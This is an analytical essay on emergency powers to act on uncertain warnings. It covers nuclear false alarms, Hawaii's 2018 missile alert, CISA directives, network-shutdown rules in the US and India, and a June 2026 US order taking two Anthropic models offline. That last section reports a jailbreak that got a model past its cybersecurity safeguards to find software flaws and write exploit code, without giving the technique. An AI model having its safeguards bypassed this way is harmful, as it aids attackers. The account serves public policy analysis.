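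Requiring two people to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles missed alarms, because either person can block the response. Requiring agreement from any two of three people produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed alarms than relying on one person, although there may not be time to find and brief all three.

All these figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If the hospital grant requires two independent monitoring teams to confirm an attack, p rises from 8% after one alarm to 89% after two. But if half of each team's false alarms come from a faulty sensor that both teams read, the sensor causes both teams to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of quiet days, which is fifty times the rate for independent errors. In that case p after two alarms is only about 14%, although the director sees the same two confirmations.

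### NORAD's false attacks

Shortly before 9 am on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at its backup in Maryland, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that this made it look like more than a local glitch. But the matching displays were very weak evidence of a real attack, because they all came from NORAD's computers, and a test had accidentally fed a simulated attack into them.

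Some of the command posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode in a memorandum to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded that month (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed discrepancies like this within a minute, and a conference of senior officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a figure of eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared to when NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

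*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that by then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memorandum that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The memorandum is probably the better evidence because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the incident, although he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

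In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more false alarms by replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages. This time the command posts received different numbers of missiles, and the numbers kept changing, which helped reveal the error. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that the warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars to track the missile itself. A fault that fakes one of these physical signs is unlikely to fake the other, so agreement between a satellite and a radar is much stronger evidence of an attack than agreement between two officers reading the same message.

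The American system also set a higher threshold for responses that would do more harm if the warning was false, much as the formula implies. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four warnings led to a conference of more senior officers, and none led to the kind that would have included the president. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for confirmation. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and the crews could switch the engines off again.

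Starting the engines also carried a risk, however. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, and an official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. If a precaution can look like preparation for an attack, C includes the adversary's reaction. After June, the controller usually had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

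The two senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be true, because launching fighters or starting bombers stops well short of launching missiles. But the alarms came in peacetime. During a crisis, officers would already have thought an attack more likely (a higher p), and the same false display might have raised their estimate above the threshold.

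Engineers could not establish exactly what had gone wrong in 1979. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander reported that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force spent $16 million moving software testing to a separate site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). That prevents one kind of error, but Hart and Goldwater expected others. They also worried that officers busy tracing a stray signal might be slow to recognise a real attack.

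One recommendation is to keep the job of deciding whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding to it. The same advice applies to pre-delegation. If the person who holds the delegated authority also decides whether the trigger has occurred, a misreading by that one person is enough to cause a wrongful act.

### Stanislav Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

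Petrov had no authority to launch a counter-attack, although Gizmodo credits him with deciding not to. His job was to assess the warning and report it. He still had great influence over the outcome, because leaders who hear that a warning is false have no reason to consider retaliating. If he had reported an attack, they might have reacted out of fear, since relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

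Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Those odds are far too low to justify a nuclear launch, where C is enormous, but more than high enough to justify passing on a warning marked "doubtful", provided that the people who receive it can be trusted to wait. Petrov evidently thought it safer to give a firm answer. If he had been wrong, his leaders would have lost several of the few minutes they had.

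In a similar case in Washington, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call from his military assistant in the middle of the night reporting a Soviet attack. He waited for confirmation before waking the president, and was about a minute from calling him when the assistant rang back to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's account dates this to November 1979 and Kimball's to June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began at 2:26 am and the November one came later in the morning.

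These stories make human judgment look very reliable, but they only cover false alarms. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile at either country, so everyone who doubted a warning was right. We don't know how often a sceptical officer would dismiss a real attack.

### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:05 am on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started an unannounced missile drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". Two minutes later, one officer sent a live warning of an incoming missile to phones, radios and televisions across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented these findings to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the alert systems.

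The officer said afterwards that they had missed the word "exercise" and believed the threat was real. The FCC could not verify this because the officer refused an interview. The others in the room had understood that it was a drill, so a rule requiring a second officer's consent would very probably have stopped the alert. Instead, the software showed the sender the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which it also showed before a test.

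| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from reaching more phones and stations |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a formal correction |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA for advice |
| 8:31 | An official starts to write the correction |
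| 8:45 | The correction goes out on the alert systems |

The 8:12 cancellation did not correct the warnings already on people's phones. The Congressional Research Service (2018) found that Representative Tulsi Gabbard checked with the Hawaii National Guard and announced on Twitter at 8:19 that the alarm was false, a minute before the agency did. The governor repeated this at 8:24. He said he could not do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password.

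*FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, established that Hawaii already had the power to send the correction without FEMA's permission. Staff said they knew this but wanted advice on which type of message to use because the first one had been so serious. One official's account said that the correction went out "after getting authorization" from FEMA, and FEMA asked for a change of wording.

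However, the call to FEMA took only a few minutes. Eighteen minutes passed between the director's call to the governor and the meeting about a correction, and the state agency took another 14 minutes to write and send it. Although the agency had a template for missile alerts, it had none for retracting them.

### Authority to cancel

A grant of emergency power should therefore say who may cancel the act, and make cancelling at least as quick as acting. In the hospital example, if the director can disconnect the network alone but needs a committee to reconnect it, the harm from a mistaken disconnection (C) is much larger than the drafter probably assumed. At 10 per hour, a day spent collecting signatures adds 240 to C.

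People with permission to cancel an alert also need the means to do it. DHS OIG reports that Monterey Park, California, sent a live alert instead of a test and could not withdraw it because its software had no such function. Subordinates also have to stop when told to. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still working through the response to the original alarm.

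A drafter might let more people cancel an emergency action than start one, since reconnecting a hospital does little harm if the alarm was false. But a mistaken cancellation during a real cyberattack reconnects the hospital to the malicious code, and a false all-clear during a missile attack sends people out of their shelters. Whoever decides whether to cancel should use the same formula, with the two losses swapped. The cancellation order must also be hard to fake, or an attacker could send one.

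Hawaii now requires two officers to approve every alert and has a correction template. Congress responded with a law in December 2019 that gives the authority to originate missile alerts "primarily" to the federal government, although the secretary of homeland security may delegate it, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). This puts the decision closer to the military sensors but adds a step before the public can be warned of a real missile.

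### Judgment or a fixed rule

Stock exchanges have automated one such decision. Under American rules in force since 2013, a market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the day. Nobody has to reach or persuade an official, and traders know the thresholds in advance. The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, and trading resumed after each pause.

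A fixed rule is suitable here because the trigger is a published number that anyone can check, whereas a missile warning is an inference about something nobody in the command post can see. A short halt also does little harm compared with a nuclear launch, and it ends automatically.

Fixed thresholds produce both missed alarms and false alarms. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The US circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices fall too far, was then set at 10% and never tripped. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended it. Critics argued that the rule helped cause the falls it was meant to stop, because investors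 rushed to sell before trading was halted.

The officers who recognized NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 did so partly by comparing the display with the satellites and radars, a test that a computer could also have applied. A fixed rule requiring both kinds of sensor to agree would have rejected those alarms, and probably Petrov's too. It would not have helped with a fault that its designers had not imagined. An officer is most useful in such cases because he or she can ask what else might explain the signal.

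The two methods can also work in sequence. A fixed rule could disconnect the hospital network for 15 minutes as soon as the malicious code appeared, then reconnect it unless the duty director extended the order. On the earlier figures, a false alarm would cause a loss of 12.5, so if the pause preserved the chance to prevent the whole loss, the probability threshold for triggering it would be under 3%. The director could use the pause to look at the evidence and try to call the prime minister.

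## Standing powers to disconnect networks

Real officials already hold powers much like the duty director's in the invented hospital case. Most of these powers are standing, so an official can use them without first trying to reach the head of government.

A government may disconnect its own computers, order a private company to close its network, or cut the public's connection to stop people from communicating. Cutting off the public usually requires a company's help as well. The table lists the main American and Indian powers.

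| Act | Who may order it | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting US civilian agencies' systems | Director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | A known or reasonably suspected threat that is substantial | No fixed maximum, but the "shortest period practicable" |
| Closing a private wire network in the US (section 706) | President | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides |
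| Cutting mobile service in part of the US (SOP 303) | State homeland security advisers or the federal homeland security department | Emergencies such as a bomb that a phone could set off | Until the official who asked for the cut asks for service to return |
| Cutting the public's connection in India | Central or state home secretary, or an authorised stand-in | Public emergency or public safety | 15 days per order, or 24 hours for a stand-in's order that nobody confirms |

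### Orders to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the US government's civilian networks. Its power to issue emergency directives comes from section 3553(h) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code (govinfo, *Public Printing and Documents*). The section lets the secretary of homeland security order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" regarding an information system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. Military and intelligence systems are exempt.

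A separate statute passes this power to CISA's director, who does not have to wait for the secretary. The president can direct how the department uses it, but nobody has to ask the president before issuing a directive. The power belongs to the post, so an acting director can use it. Brandon Wales was acting director during the SolarWinds emergency of December 2020, and Madhu Gottumukkala was acting director in February 2026, when CISA found attackers exploiting flaws in Cisco network equipment. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026), agencies had until 11:59 pm on 26 February to list their affected systems and until 5 pm the next day to install updates.

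A directive must state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible and last no longer than necessary. The department must notify the White House budget director and the affected agencies immediately, and report to Congress every year. No higher authority has to ratify a directive, and the statute sets no date on which directives lapse.

Congress put stricter limits on a faster power in the same section. If a threat is imminent and a directive would probably come too late, the secretary may use the government's own intrusion-prevention systems against it. The secretary must first notify the budget director and the head and chief information officer of each agency concerned, must tell Congress within seven days, and may not delegate the decision. The power meant for the most urgent cases therefore depends on reaching one person. An acting secretary could presumably use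 it if the secretary were dead or ill, but nobody could if the secretary were well but unreachable, such as on a plane without a working telephone. Congress may have been cautious because an agency's staff carry out a directive themselves and can object to a mistake, whereas here the department acts directly on another agency's traffic.

### SolarWinds

Many agencies used Orion, a program sold by SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers could download from late March to early June 2020. A security firm discovered the campaign in November and disclosed it in December.

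CISA's *ED 21-01*, issued on Sunday 13 December, ordered departments to disconnect or power down a range of Orion versions immediately and to report by noon on Monday. Departments with the right staff first had to copy the machines' memory, because switching a computer off destroys evidence. Nobody could reconnect the machines until CISA gave permission.

The response was quick, but it came more than eight months after the first infected update. Detection took nearly all of that time, which no delegation of authority could have saved. A National Security Council official told GAO that attackers had compromised nine federal agencies.

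A CISA official said most agencies with affected versions completed the required steps, but the evidence comes from the agencies' own reports. Of 23 large civilian agencies, five said they had seen suspicious activity, and six said they didn't keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. Disconnection closed one route into those six agencies' networks but didn't show whether the intruders had already used it. The attackers also had routes that did not involve Orion. Several agencies still had work to finish in June 2021.

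The order also covered some versions that turned out to be clean. CISA published a shorter list of infected versions on 18 December, five days after the order. Agencies running the clean versions had lost a monitoring tool unnecessarily, but they could get it back. By 6 January CISA was letting agencies that accepted the risk run an upgraded version, subject to security conditions. Issuing an overly broad order and narrowing it within days is reasonable when the action does limited harm and is easy to reverse.

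The directive itself lasted much longer. It was to stay in force until every agency had installed the repaired software or CISA otherwise terminated it. CISA closed it in January 2026, together with nine others (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*), and said the ten had achieved their purpose, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. The delay probably did little harm, since most agencies could use Orion again long before then. But "shortest period practicable" is a weak limit if an emergency order can stay in force for five years.

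### Ivanti

In January 2024 attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti gateways, which staff use to reach their office networks remotely. CISA's first directive, on 19 January, required agencies to protect the devices with temporary fixes. Attackers soon found ways around some of these fixes. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* ordered agencies to disconnect the devices by 11:59 pm on 2 February.

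The second order also set out how to reconnect. An agency had to reset each device to its factory state, rebuild it with newer software, and replace the passwords and digital keys that attackers might have copied. It then had to report by 5 February. Because the conditions were written down, most agencies could restore service without waiting for CISA to approve each case. A week after the deadline for disconnecting, CISA had to correct its instructions. Its *Supplemental Direction V2* (2024) gave agencies until 12 February to install a further update on any gateway they had returned to service.

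The disconnection came too late to protect CISA itself. CISA's director wrote in a letter published by Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, that the agency had quickly complied with the 19 January directive. Attackers still got into two of its systems around 25 January. One system held personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that anyone had stolen the data, but it could not rule out theft because the system was so old.

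CISA could have ordered disconnection on 19 January, so the missed alarm did not result from a lack of authority. It tried the milder remedy first, as the requirement to use the least intrusive means encourages. That was defensible at the time, because a fix was available and unplugging the gateways would have shut many employees out of their networks. But drafters who require the mildest adequate measure can expect officials to occasionally choose one that proves inadequate.

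In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a standing directive telling agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and leave lower-risk ones until later. Rules like this should reduce how often the director has to declare an emergency.

### Closing a private network

CISA's directives do not bind private companies. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the broadest American power to close private networks.

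Under the section, the president may close radio stations, or let a government department take them over, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. The president may close a wire network only after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government must compensate owners in both cases.

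Congress wrote these words for telephones, telegraphs and broadcasting, and no president has used them to close part of the internet. They are broad enough that a court might well apply them to internet cables, including those into a data centre that runs an AI system. Lawyers disagree about whether a president would need clearer authority from Congress to close something so many people depend on.

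Section 706 does not solve the problem of an unreachable president. A 1984 executive order put the director of the White House science office in charge of exercising the section's wartime powers, but only once the president had issued instructions.

In June 2010 senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. The director of a new federal cybersecurity centre would then order protective measures at critical private systems, such as those that run power grids. The measures had to be the least disruptive available and would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed them. A Senate committee approved the bill with an amendment that required Congress to agree to any extension beyond 120 days.

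Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch", and civil liberties groups objected that its definition of an emergency was vague. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a blunter power, which their bill would limit. The bill would indeed have limited the measures a president could take, since it aimed at specific systems and set deadlines. But it would also have let a president act in more situations, because declaring a cyber emergency did not require proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

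The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days during mass protests, which made the nickname far more damaging. The next month the sponsors introduced a new version with a clause denying the president or any other official the authority to shut down the internet, but the new bill also failed. Under either bill the president had to declare the emergency, so neither would have helped an official who could not reach the White House.

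### Mobile phones and SOP 303

American authorities can cut mobile service under Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), a much less prominent arrangement. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials shut down mobile networks in road tunnels in New York because a phone can detonate a bomb, but nobody had coordinated the decision. The federal government and the phone companies agreed on SOP 303 in 2006 to handle future shutdowns of this kind.

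A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee, or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security decides that a shutdown is needed. The request goes to a federal telecommunications watch centre, whose staff check that the caller is genuine and ask a series of questions about whether a shutdown is necessary. They then pass the decision to the companies in the area. The same process restores service. A shutdown can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area, and it does not require approval from the president, a governor or a judge.

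The check on the caller's identity is meant to confirm that the caller has the authority to order a shutdown. Without it, anyone who could imitate a state official might switch off a city's phones. Even a justified shutdown does some harm, because it also blocks calls to the emergency services, possibly just after a bomb has gone off.

In August 2011, San Francisco's commuter railway, BART, cut mobile service in several of its downtown stations for about three hours. Protesters were planning to demonstrate there over a killing by BART's police, and managers wanted to stop them from coordinating by phone. BART switched off equipment it controlled in its own stations, without using SOP 303, which most Americans had never heard of at the time. The protest did not take place, but the shutdown also left passengers underground unable to call for help on their mobile phones.

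BART defended the shutdown as a safety measure, and crowded platforms beside fast trains are dangerous. But BART expected the protest and could have sent more staff or closed a station instead. Its board adopted a narrower policy that December, and a 2013 California law generally requires a court order before a government body interrupts phone service. In an extreme emergency, officials may act first and apply to the court within hours.

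The episode drew attention to other agencies' powers to shut down networks. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of SOP 303. The department first said it could not find the document, then released a copy with almost everything blacked out. A federal judge ruled for EPIC in November 2013, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in February 2015. The appeals court accepted that publishing the document could help someone defeat a shutdown and so endanger lives, even though the department could not identify the people at risk. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

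The court's reasoning is plausible as grounds for withholding the questions that staff ask, since a hoaxer could prepare answers. It is a much weaker reason for withholding how often officials have used the procedure, for how long, and with what result. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the questions work.

### India's rules

India's rules for disconnecting the public from networks are closer to pre-delegation than the American rules because they let another official act when the authorized one cannot, though neither official is an elected leader.

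The rules of August 2017, reproduced in LegitQuest's *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017), gave the power to the home secretaries of the central government and of each state, who are senior civil servants. "In unavoidable circumstances", when it was not feasible to obtain their direction first, an officer whom the home secretary had authorised could issue the order. That officer had to rank at least as high as a joint secretary to the central government. The order lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours, according to the text in the legal database CYRILLA.

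The order also had to go to a review committee by the next working day. In a state, the committee was chaired by the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, and included two other secretaries. It had five working days to meet and record whether the order complied with the law. No judge, legislator or outsider took part, and the 2017 text did not expressly let the committee cancel an order.

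New rules replaced these on 22 November 2024. The draft kept the same authorities for issuing and reviewing orders, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The final text, as printed by LegitQuest, requires written reasons and again allows a joint secretary to act when "unavoidable circumstances" make an order by the home secretary unfeasible. An order that the home secretary does not confirm still lapses after 24 hours, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. The government must now publish every order with its reasons, area and duration, which may not exceed 15 days (Agrawal (2024), in *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*). A 2020 amendment introduced the 15-day limit.

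The rules specify the officer's rank, a trigger, a deadline for confirmation and a review by other officials. But they do not define "unavoidable circumstances" or require the stand-in to record an attempt to reach the home secretary. The deadlines also come too late for short shutdowns. An order that cuts off a district from 6 am to 6 pm can end 12 hours before anyone has to confirm it. If the officer issues it on a Monday, the committee may not meet until the following Monday.

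Rajasthan let its divisional commissioners, who each run a group of districts, order shutdowns in the home secretary's place. In September 2021, commissioners suspended mobile internet in several districts during a teacher recruitment exam to stop candidates from cheating. In practice, the fallback had become an ordinary way to issue an order. The state had known the exam date for months, so it is hard to see why the home secretary could not have decided.

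### The Kashmir case

Before 2017, district officials ordered shutdowns mainly under a general law on public order, and it was sometimes impossible to find out who was responsible. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, reported that after a six-month mobile internet ban in Kashmir, a right-to-information request showed that no state authority knew who had imposed it.

The central government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, just before it removed the state's constitutional autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown because her newspaper could not publish normally. On 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that a shutdown must be necessary and proportionate, and that an indefinite one is unlawful. The court required governments to publish their orders so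 that people could challenge them, and review committees to reassess a continuing shutdown every seven working days.

The court told the authorities to review their own orders but did not restore anyone's connection, and Kashmir did not get fast mobile internet back until February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began. In May 2020, when campaigners asked for faster service during the pandemic, the court referred the question to a special committee of three senior officials, led by the central home secretary. A court may reasonably hesitate to second-guess security officials about an insurgency, but the judges had just said that independent scrutiny mattered, and they gave that job to a committee led by the ministry responsible for security policy in the territory.

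### Whether anyone reviews the shutdowns

The evidence about reviews is patchy, which is a serious defect. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee reported that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept a record of shutdowns, and that nobody in government had studied whether they worked. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, reported in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them had not published their orders, despite the Supreme Court's ruling.

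A committee may have met even if its order was not published. In 2024 the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir told the Supreme Court that reviews had taken place, but they had not published the results. One judge remarked that such orders were not meant to be kept in a cupboard. An unpublished review may still restrain an official who knows that colleagues will ask questions, but it does not help a shopkeeper who wants to challenge the order. There is also little sign that committees have often found a shutdown unlawful.

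The limit on duration has been easy to avoid. After ethnic violence broke out in Manipur in May 2023, the state government kept mobile internet off for most of the next seven months by issuing a series of short orders, each within the limit.

The #KeepItOn coalition, an international network of campaign groups, counted 116 shutdowns in India in 2023 and 84 in 2024. Only Myanmar had more in 2024, with 85. The coalition relies partly on news reports, so it probably misses some local shutdowns. A long statewide shutdown can also count the same as a brief one in a single district, so the fall in 2024 may not mean that fewer people lost their connections.

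### Easy to use and locally held

Most of these decisions are local. In 2018 the telecom minister, Manoj Sinha, told parliament that the central home ministry said it had never used its power under the 2017 rules (Business Standard, *MHA has not exercised its power to shut telecom services*). By then state authorities had ordered many shutdowns.

Local officials have a good argument for holding the power, because a false rumour can start a riot within hours and a district officer knows the neighbourhoods better than a minister in Delhi. But they also shut down the internet for other reasons. Of the 127 shutdowns that Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation counted for 2020 to 2022, 54 concerned protests and 37 were meant to prevent cheating in exams. Officials also have little proof that shutdowns calm a crowd. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the political scientist Jan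 Rydzak compared Indian protests in 2016 and found that shutdowns tended to go with more violence. This gives no support to the claim that shutdowns prevent violence, though it doesn't show that they cause it, since officials are more likely to cut the internet where they already expect trouble.

The threshold formula may help explain why officials order so many shutdowns. Suppose a shutdown does 100 units of harm to a district if no riot is coming, and prevents a net 100 units of harm if one is. An official who counted all of this harm would act only when the chance of a riot was above 50%. But residents and businesses bear nearly all the harm of a needless shutdown, while superiors will blame the official for a riot. If the official feels only 5 of the 100 units of harm, the threshold falls to 5/105, or about 5%. Even an honest official may then cut off the district when there is a 95%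 chance that no riot is coming.

CISA's incentives are different because the burden of its directives falls on other government departments. They have lawyers, budgets and easy access to the White House, so they can make a needless order unpleasant for the director who issued it. The SolarWinds order was only the fifth emergency directive the agency had issued, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*. A shopkeeper in Rajasthan whose card reader stops working during a shutdown has no comparable way to complain, and the connection is usually back by the time a lawyer has found the order.

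## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 pm that night and got it back on 1 July.

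The department used a standing power over exports, which it had applied to AI mainly by restricting sales of computer chips. It did not have to declare an emergency first, and by most accounts President Trump knew about the order and wanted it.

### The jailbreak

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

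Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

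The public heard the government's case mostly from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

Anthropic replied that the technique had led Fable to find a few minor software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. It then gave the same task to other models, including weaker ones of its own and some from competitors. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

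So both sides accepted that the jailbreak worked. They disagreed about L in the threshold formula, the loss that a shutdown would avoid. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, switching Fable off prevents little. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response to it was disproportionate. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

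The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but it doesn't seem to have published them. The government's best argument is probably that Amazon's researchers needed only two days to find a way through, so someone else might soon have found a broader way to unlock Mythos's abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked those abilities broadly, although it expected that someone eventually would.

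### Who decided, and how fast

| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy warns Bessent |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
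| 26 June | The department lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick had telephoned Amodei that day "at the direction of President Trump". Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the president had agreed with Amazon's concerns. Trump told Axios (2026) the following week that he had seen Anthropic as a national security threat "a week ago, maybe", but in the published remarks he did not claim to have ordered the shutdown.

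Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a House committee another account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. These accounts are compatible. Most likely, Trump approved the shutdown and Lutnick signed because his department held the legal power.

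Senior officials held an emergency meeting and tried to call Amodei, but about 75 minutes passed before he took the call, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by Digital Today. The same report gives a 24-hour period for the government's request that Anthropic withdraw the models voluntarily, which may be separate from the request with the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic later announced a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

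The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's warning and less than five hours after Anthropic received the letter. That is quick for a government and a large company, but far too slow for an attack like the hypothetical one on the hospitals, which did its damage in 60 minutes.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

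After reading the letter, Amodei realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and he called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The restriction on foreigners was therefore a legal means to a general shutdown. By itself, it would have been a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used Fable just as well as a foreign one.

The order would have been better suited to an earlier worry about foreign access to Mythos. A couple of weeks before, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions reports that this was a South Korean telecommunications provider.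 The source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn the foreign company's access without needing a threat.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days of testing before wider release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would run classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. It would design the process with CISA and the Treasury by 1 August. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in the classified testing. The order also stated explicitly that it did not create any mandatory licensing of models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald,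 *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping US order*.

Officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic had not broken any legal requirement under it, since the process was voluntary and agencies had not yet designed it. Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, saying that officials had received several notices of the launch and had not objected. The source's account is easier to believe, because the government had no formal approval process at the time.

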